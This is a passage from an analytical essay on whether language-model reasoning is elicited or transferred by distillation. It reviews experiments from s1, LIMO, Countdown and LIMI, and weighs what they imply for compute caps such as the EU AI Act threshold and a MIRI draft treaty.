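DeepSeek's smallest student is a counterexample to a simple link between pretraining compute and scores after distillation. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5. Training 1.5 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than a quarter of the estimate for Qwen1.5-32B. The extra mathematical training would have had to add 46 trillion tokens to make up the difference. Yet the student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, nearly three times the older model's 10.0%. The student learned from 800,000 samples and Qwen1.5-32B from 817, so the older model might have done as well with the same training, in which case its score was not a ceiling.

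### Small students and long traces

Models of different sizes from one family make a cleaner comparison because they share most of their training data. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten instruct models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One copy of each model was trained on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and another on short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests. The compute estimates assume that every size of Qwen2.5 was pretrained on all 18 trillion tokens.

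| Student | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.4 × 10²² | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Scores rise steadily with compute, and only the larger models benefit from long traces. Small students also learned less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one. The 0.5B student averaged 20.4 after training on a 3B model's solutions and 16.9 after training on a 72B model's. The 32B student did better with the larger teacher, scoring 59.5 against 53.0. These results are the best evidence for the compute claim, at least in its weaker version.

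The relationship between size and performance does not carry over well to another family. Llama-3.3-70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B but scored about the same, 58.2, after training on long traces. Size was not the only factor within the Qwen family either. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces hurt a small mathematics specialist, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, much less than the general model of the same size. Small base models also had more trouble with long traces than small instruct models did. Both results suggest that a student needs some grounding in mathematics before it can use long traces, and that training on the right text can provide this without making the model larger.

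How the student is trained matters too. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, its average rose to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. This suggests that it learned something from the long traces, though the differences are only two or three points and some of the gain may be chance.

More data also removes much of the apparent limit. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained nine instruct models on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and averaged their scores over AIME 2024, MATH500 and another competition set. With 8,000 traces the students generally got worse, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With 16,000 traces Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score, and with 32,000 it reached 66%. Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly passed its starting score with 32,000. Only the smallest models never recovered. After 220,000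 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had gone from 14% to 11%, and Google's Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to length. After 8,000 traces, the share of answers in which Qwen models reflected on their work rose from under 5% to about 75%, though the models could not yet recheck their work reliably. In the 1.5B and 3B models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. Longer answers have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each calculation right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 calculations without error, but only a 30% chance of completing 120. On invented arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 after the same training, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

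The drop in the 14B model is hard to reconcile with *s1* and *LIMO*, whose students improved a lot from about a thousand traces. Those students were larger, but the training recipe may also matter. *LIMO* trained its student for 15 passes over the examples. Luo and colleagues used the same settings for every set of traces, so the students with the fewest traces probably had the least training.

Models of a billion parameters or less do seem to have a limit that more traces don't remove. It's unclear whether pretraining compute sets that limit, because small models have fewer parameters as well as less pretraining compute. Giving Qwen2.5-0.5B six times as many pretraining tokens would use as much compute as Qwen2.5-3B took, but none of these experiments included that test, and a model that small may not have the capacity to learn what it would need.

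### Two 3B models and a number game

If a tiny amount of extra training makes two models of the same size behave alike, a difference in pretraining compute cannot be the main reason they behaved differently before. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search more than mathematical knowledge.

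Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to the four behaviours that Sun and colleagues noted in Qwen models but not in Llama models: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning therefore had more of these behaviours to strengthen in Qwen.

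The researchers then taught Llama the behaviours by fine-tuning it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions to 1,000 Countdown problems, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, provided they contained the behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at about 30 to 35%, so the benefit didn't come just from learning to write longer answers.

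Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that showed the four behaviours. This too brought it level with Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a control set of the same size that largely lacked the behaviours helped little. For a 3B model, training on 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a two-millionth of what 18 trillion tokens would take, so Llama had not been held back by a shortage of compute.

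However, Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer, with instructions to include the behaviours, so Llama was learning partly from a larger model's writing. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and checking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Qwen-2.5-3B may therefore also have learned these behaviours from model-written or instruction data in its pretraining, though nobody outside the developer can confirm this.

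They also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the behaviours more often than the 3B Llama but less often than the 3B Qwen. Ye and colleagues say that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning. Training the 70B model on those tokens alone would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Qwen-2.5-3B. Extra compute helped within the Llama family but did not make up for a difference in training text.

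These results come from one game, and a model that backtracks may still be unable to solve AIME problems. Reinforcement learning also produced most of the gains after the initial examples. The experiment shows that a small amount of extra training can make later gains possible, but not that every gap between base models can be closed so easily.

### Equal compute, different limits

The usual difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what a large base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training their own small models (100 million parameters) on invented word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, presented as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.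 An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final result are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems within the original range, accuracy improved but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues found for large models. On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but only when the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model, at 11 to 14 operations. Training on much longer problems produced too few successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues argue that these results reconcile the two sides of the debate over sharpening, because studies that find no new coverage mostly use tasks that pretraining already covered well.

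Another experiment is more directly relevant to compute. The base models all learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but they differed in how much of their pretraining text consisted of two-operation problems in a second kind of story. The researchers then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning, on problems of every length in both kinds of story.

Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining text. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The base models were all the same size and were each pretrained on 10 billion tokens, using about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the large difference in their limits came from about 1% of the text.

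Later training also moved the limit that pretraining had set. Zhang and colleagues also tried a midtraining stage on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. For the same total compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. This midtraining resembles distillation, except that the solutions came from a program instead of a teacher model. It extended the base model's range, as the transfer view would predict.

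These models are small and trained only on arithmetic stories, so they are very different from any model a cap would cover. The experiments also don't vary the amount of pretraining, so they show that equal compute can lead to different limits, but not how much the limit would rise with additional compute. One could measure this by saving copies of a base model at several points in one long pretraining run, such as Olmo 3's, and training each copy on the same traces. Compute would increase from copy to copy while the mix of text stayed nearly the same.

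### How much a teacher can pass on

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining itself. In this case the student learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well this works for models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They start from a formula for the loss of a model trained without a teacher, where loss is the average penalty for its next-token predictions:

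L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow. If N is small, the first fraction stays large however many tokens the model is trained on, so compute cannot fully make up for a lack of size.

The loss of a distilled student follows a similar pattern:

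L_S = L_T + h × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's size and D_S the number of tokens in the distillation. The factor h depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student could have done alone. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but h rises, and beyond some point the rise in h outweighs the fall in L_T, so a student can learn less from an excellent teacher than from a mediocre one. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn. A difference in size is only one example. This explanation fits the small Qwen students, which learned less from the 72B model than from the 3B one, and the mathematics specialist, which handled long traces better than its size would suggest.

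With enough data and compute, ordinary training always catches up with distillation. A teacher lets a student of a given size reach a given loss with less training, up to a threshold that grows with the student's size, but it does not lower the best loss the student could eventually reach. For a developer with a fixed budget, distillation is an advantage only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who must train a teacher for a single student would do better to spend that compute on the student directly.

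The compute saved by distillation depends on whether the teacher's compute is counted along with the student's. For example, a 1B-parameter student might be distilled on 100 billion tokens from an 8B-parameter teacher that was itself trained on 160 billion.

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
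| Training the teacher | 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The student's own training is about 6% of the total. An estimate like the one made for Qwen would include only the top row. Busbridge and colleagues extrapolate their formula to students above 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10²⁵ FLOP, and find that the best plan splits the compute about equally among the three rows. Their largest models used far less compute, so this is a rough guide at best.

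We can't infer the ceiling for reasoning from their results, because they measured loss on English web text and their student learned from a teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. Reasoning traces are much more concentrated training data. Training on the 920 traces that Hu and colleagues used would barely change a model's loss on web pages, but it more than tripled their model's score on AIME 2024.

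### Why the link to compute loosens

A base model's training data may include model-written text or reasoning traces, as with Qwen2 and Olmo 3, so a developer may be using a teacher even without a separate distillation step. A FLOP count gives the same weight to a token of a strong model's worked solution as to a token of an advertisement, and it excludes the compute that went into the strong model. As stronger models write or select more of the training text, a base model trained with a given amount of compute can start with more of what reasoning requires.

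This also makes it harder to tell whether distillation elicits skills or transfers them. If a few traces bring out a skill, an experimenter would call it elicitation, even if the base model had learned the skill from a teacher's solutions.

Better algorithms weaken the link further. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 6 a year, or 9 to 36 over two years, with wide uncertainty. At those rates, a base model as good as Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take between 1 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP two years later, less than the estimate for Qwen1.5-32B. This is only an illustration, since an average rate may not hold for models of one size or for reasoning. It is also hard in such estimates to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, some of which comes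 from other models.

This progress is compatible with the weaker version of the compute claim, because at any one time a developer with more compute can use the same improved methods and will probably still get a better base model. But the level of ability that a fixed number of FLOP produces soon changes as methods improve.

The best-known example at the frontier is GPT-5, which reasons better than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the figures. At the rates that Ho and colleagues give, half a year of progress is equivalent to having 1.7 to 2.4 times as much compute, which could offset a moderate difference by itself. GPT-5 also had extensive reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not. The comparison is good evidence that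 total training compute does not correctly rank models from different months. It is much weaker evidence about base models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-5's compute went into pretraining, or how well GPT-4.5's base model would have reasoned after the same post-training.

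## What each view implies for a cap on base-model compute

A cap on base-model compute can work even though equal compute can produce base models of very different ability. For it to work, every base model trained under the cap must stay below some level of ability, and post-training must not lift any of them past that level. The elicitation and transfer views disagree about the second condition.

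### The argument in premises

The argument that elicitation makes a cap bind more tightly has four premises. The version here is a reconstruction and doesn't follow any one advocate's wording.

1. Post-training cannot take a model past what its base model can reach.
2. Pretraining compute fixes how far a base model can reach.
3. The cap counts that compute.
4. The reach that the cap allows falls short of the danger.
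5. Therefore, no model trained under the cap becomes dangerous, whatever anyone does to it afterwards.

The conclusion follows only if "reach" means the same thing throughout, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes all the premises true. If reach means coverage with, say, 1,024 attempts, a regulator could measure it, but premise 1 would be false, because Tang and Yang's 4B student solved far more trees on its first attempt after distillation than it could have solved in 1,024 attempts before. If reach means whatever the network's existing machinery could do in the best possible order, premise 1 is more plausible, but nobody knows how to measure reach in this sense, so nobody can check premise 4.

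The main evidence for elicitation doesn't establish premise 1 on either reading. *s1* and *LIMO* show that about a thousand traces can produce large gains, but they don't rule out larger gains from further training. *s1* also leaves open whether a thousand examples could match DeepSeek's student model, which learned from 800 times as many.

Elicitation does not support premise 2 either. All reasoning ability could come from pretraining and still depend mostly on the choice of text, as in the small models whose limits depended on 1% of their training data. A weaker premise would be enough for the argument, namely that no base model trained under the cap can pass a certain level of ability with the data and methods available at the time. That premise is defensible, but the level rises as data and methods improve, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year.

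### A presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban at 10²⁴

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what a rule counts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid training such a model, so its threshold is not a cap.

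A ban exists only in proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The more detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set three thresholds, which they describe as best guesses open to revision.

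| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, post-training run | 10²³ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²² | Advance report and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |

The draft requires neither a report nor approval below 10²² FLOP. Between the limits, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility.

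The draft defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, and it counts all further training of models older than the treaty as post-training. According to the commentary, the 10²³ limit is meant for those older models. Many of them have public weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them, but think a treaty could still stop large modifications.

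These limits leave out the teacher's compute and the total compute across successive training runs, both of which matter for distillation. The draft counts operations that adjust a model's parameters, so the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher and generate the traces. The AI Act is broader on paper, because its recitals include synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute. The draft's articles on definitions and training set a limit for each run but give no rule for adding up successive runs on one model.

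Premise 4 is a judgement about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

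### How little distillation costs

Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B, the base model behind *s1* and *LIMO*, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation from parameters and tokens. The fine-tuning for *s1* took about seven H100-hours. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, which gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute for a run on 800,000 traces like DeepSeek's depends on their length, and the estimate below assumes an average of 5,000 tokens per trace and three passes through the data. It also assumes that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, used 37 billion parameters for each token and that all of its traces were usable.

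| Step | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces (*s1*) | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003% |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 traces | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| Writing the 800,000 traces | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |

Doubling the length of the traces would double the figures in the last two rows but wouldn't change the conclusion. The fine-tuning would need approval under the MIRI draft only if the traces averaged more than 21,000 tokens. Small-scale elicitation and large-scale transfer therefore both take little compute compared with pretraining. The two views differ on how much such training can improve a model, not on whether a developer would have enough compute to do it.

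A 10²⁴ FLOP cap in force at the time would have forbidden the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B, and therefore the student that both *s1* and *LIMO* used. A 10²⁵ cap would have allowed both that model and the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because Qwen2.5-32B already exists, anyone could still repeat the *s1* experiment without permission if the draft took effect tomorrow. The experiment used a thousandth of the compute that triggers monitoring and ran on 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

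DeepSeek's student models show what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might have kept out of reach in early 2025. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B assumes 15 trillion training tokens, and the figure in the first row excludes the additional mathematical training that row's model received.

| Base model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Allowed under 10²⁴ | AIME 2025 after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes | 22.8 |
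| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | 49.6 |

The cap would have made a real difference to this group. But the 32B version of Olmo 3, released later in 2025, did about as well on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on traces alone as DeepSeek's 32B student, whose base model had taken three times the compute. Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it trained on the full 5.9 trillion tokens. Cutting that to about 5 trillion would have brought it under the cap, probably with little loss in performance.

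The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and its 32B student is also weaker evidence about evading a cap than it seems, because by these estimates the teacher's training took hardly more compute than the student's. A more relevant test would pair a student far below the cap with a teacher far above it. Llama-3.1-8B comes closer, since R1 used five or six times as much compute. The student trained from it gained a great deal from the traces but still scored 42 points below R1 on AIME 2025.

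### If the ability is already in the base model

If the elicitation view is right, a cap on pretraining compute limits everything a developer can do with a new base model. But the view also counts against caps, because it implies that somebody could draw out a model's latent abilities in an afternoon. Test scores would then understate what every base model, whether permitted under the cap or already released, can easily be made to do.

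A model's score can be far below its ceiling. Even after Yue and colleagues' longest reinforcement learning run, accuracy on unseen problems was less than half of the base model's coverage, so the training drew out only part of the ability that coverage suggests the model has. If someone discovered a better method after a treaty took effect, it would work on every old set of weights.

A limit on post-training offers little protection here. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP is 10,000 times the compute used in the *s1* run. A rule strict enough to prevent such a run would have to cover jobs as small as about seven hours on a single H100, and inspectors would have no realistic way to enforce it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. On the elicitation view, pretraining has already set the upper limit on what those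 models can do, and no treaty can lower it.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control the use of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. They based that judgement on how the models behaved after the post-training available then. If much of a model's ability stays hidden until someone finds a good way to draw it out, governments have to stop earlier than the models' behaviour indicates, and a safe cap on compute has to be lower.

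Some elicitation requires no training run. In *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026), a strong and a weak model attempted the same tasks. Another strong model compared their actions, wrote down lessons from the differences and merged them into a text document, which the weak model read before each new task. A document drawn from 99 spreadsheet tasks raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on 200 others from 28.0% to 71.7%, while its teacher scored 79.3%. Fine-tuning the same student on the same teacher's actions and reasoning brought it to between 61.5% and 72.3% after several passes. For a different teacher and student, the comparison and merging cost $3.28.

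FLOP thresholds do not apply to this method because it changes no parameters. The MIRI draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez say that a document can improve planning, checking and tool use but cannot supply a fundamental capability that the student lacks. Their students had already had extensive post-training, so the result doesn't show what a document could do for a base model. Even a short document can teach its reader a new procedure, as the example of Euclid's algorithm showed.

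### If a teacher can pass on new ways of combining steps

If a teacher can do for other skills what Tang and Yang's teacher did for trees, premise 1 is false when "reach" means coverage. The student's pretraining still matters because it supplies the steps, but two copies of the same base model could end up with very different abilities depending on which teacher trained them.

How much this weakens a cap depends on the cap's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building a model much more capable than existing ones, and a cap with that purpose can tolerate some transfer. Students that learn only from a teacher's traces usually end up less capable than the teacher, as DeepSeek's did, and the treaty would prevent anyone from training larger teachers. The best models that existed when the treaty took effect would therefore set a rough limit on capability, and each year of delay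 would raise that limit.

A cap meant to keep a dangerous skill from spreading widely would do much worse. Anyone who could use a strong model could have it write traces, then train a permitted model on them to teach it the skill. Chip monitoring would probably miss this, since writing traces is ordinary inference and the draft allows people to keep using existing models. Inspectors could recognise a teacher's traces in the data for a run above 10²² FLOP, but they would never see the data for a smaller run, which could include 800,000 traces. Preventing this kind of transfer would require limits on access to strong models or on what people may do with their output.

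The best existing teacher is not a firm limit either. With reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes learn combinations that nobody has demonstrated, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues report for chains of functions. A run of 10²³ FLOP would allow a 32.5-billion-parameter model about 38 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, counting the compute for both generating the tokens and training on them. Nobody has shown how far a model could surpass its teacher with such a run.

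Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that it might come with little warning. To reduce this risk, they propose restricting research into more efficient training. That might slow the discovery of new methods, but distillation is already public. On the transfer view, distillation is such an innovation, and it would already be in wide use when the agreement began.

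### If a teacher can pass on knowledge

Teaching a student model broad knowledge takes a lot of text, because the model has to be trained on each unrelated fact at least once. The 10²³ limit would let a developer train Qwen2.5-32B on about 510 billion further tokens, or 3% of its pretraining. That would be a lot of mathematics text, but it could not replace a general education. A limit on post-training therefore does more to support a limit on pretraining for broad knowledge than it does in the other two cases.

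A narrow body of knowledge, by contrast, can be taught with little data. Tang and Yang's fact teacher learned most of the news in 809 questions by training on them. If a student's pretraining had supplied everything needed for a dangerous task except a few hundred facts, no plausible limit on FLOP would prevent it from learning them. A model that can search documents may not need to learn the facts in training.

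Broad transfer is also possible during pretraining. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could train a new 32.5-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, and a teacher could have written or selected all of them. The draft would let inspectors see the data and object, but it sets no numerical limit on how much of the text may come from a stronger model.

### From mathematics to agents

Most of the evidence for both views comes from competition mathematics, but proposals for caps mainly concern agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps. Small changes in reliability matter more over long tasks. If an agent must get 200 steps right and never recovers from an error, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% increases its chance of completing the task from 2% to 37%. So if elicitation mainly makes models more reliable, it could change what an agent can do much more than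 it changes scores on short problems.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the counterpart of *LIMO* for agents. It collected 78 records of GPT-5 working with human partners on software and research tasks, averaging 42,400 tokens each. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a large open model, on these records raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%. One pass through the 78 records takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, even less than *s1*.

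Training on only 78 records probably did elicit abilities the model already had, but that model had been through more than ordinary pretraining. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model that used 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its midtraining included large numbers of synthetic agent records. Its developers then trained a specialist agent model with reinforcement learning, and distilled this and other specialists into the final model with millions of examples. The 78 records came after all of this, so they show how easily someone can adjust a trained agent, but not how easily someone can turn a base model into one.

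The gain may also be narrower than the headline score suggests. Xiao and colleagues used the same command-line program, SII CLI, to collect the records and to test the models. With access to it, GLM-4.5 averaged 42.1% on seven other measures of coding and tool use, and the fine-tuned model averaged 45.6%. Without it, they averaged 48.7% and about 50%. The program evidently made GLM-4.5 worse at these tasks, so the fine-tuned model may have learned, in part, how to use an unfamiliar tool. The paper's example of a good training request, a board-game project, also closely matches one of AgencyBench's ten tasks. If that project was in the training set, the headline score is too high.

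Work that starts from base models suggests that agents need far more data. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, note that pretraining text usually contains almost no records of agents at work. They midtrained an Nvidia base model on 500 billion tokens, mostly code repositories and records of software changes, with agent records making up a tenth. They then fine-tuned this model and a copy without the midtraining on the same 100 billion tokens. The tests below use real software projects, except Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. For pass@k, k is eight on Terminal-Bench and three on the others.

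| Test | Accuracy without midtraining | Accuracy with midtraining | pass@k without | pass@k with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that midtraining extends what the model can solve rather than only making it more reliable, but three or eight attempts are too few to establish that. Their comparison of training data is more informative. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens of midtraining, leaving out records of agents at work, some of them from earlier teacher models, reduced the gain on SWE-bench Verified from 3.8 points to 0.8. Both copies of the model were then fine-tuned on the same large dataset, so the model evidently learned something from those records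 that it did not learn from ordinary code or the later fine-tuning.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) also reports steady growth for a small model. Its agent performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agent midtraining tokens, improving a lot over the first 34 billion and less from there to 340 billion. This pattern resembles Sun and colleagues' results on AIME, but over billions of tokens instead of millions. Neither experiment tested whether a thousand excellent records would have produced most of the improvement.

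Agent distillation also differs from distillation in mathematics because its records contain replies from tools as well as the teacher's own words. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) gives the teacher up to four attempts at each task and keeps the first success. The student is then trained to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code, but not the tools' replies. Singhal and colleagues do the same, and they found that training on the replies makes the final agent worse. The student learns how to respond to events, so it needs varied events to learn from. Singhal and colleagues also cite evidence that records from one agent program transfer poorly to others.

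Even this larger amount of training takes little compute relative to a cap. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, so the midtraining took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the fine-tuning took another 1.8 × 10²¹. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the approximation leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long documents. The total is around the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval and about a tenth of its post-training limit. If agent ability comes mainly from such training, a developer with approval could still add it to an existing base model under the draft.

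It would also be difficult to predict what that base model could become. Singhal and colleagues report that agent tests are unreliable before post-training, and that the substitutes they tried on base models did not reliably predict the final results. They had to fine-tune each candidate model before comparing them. The short version of that test used 33 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 60 times the compute of the *s1* run but well below the draft's threshold for requiring approval.
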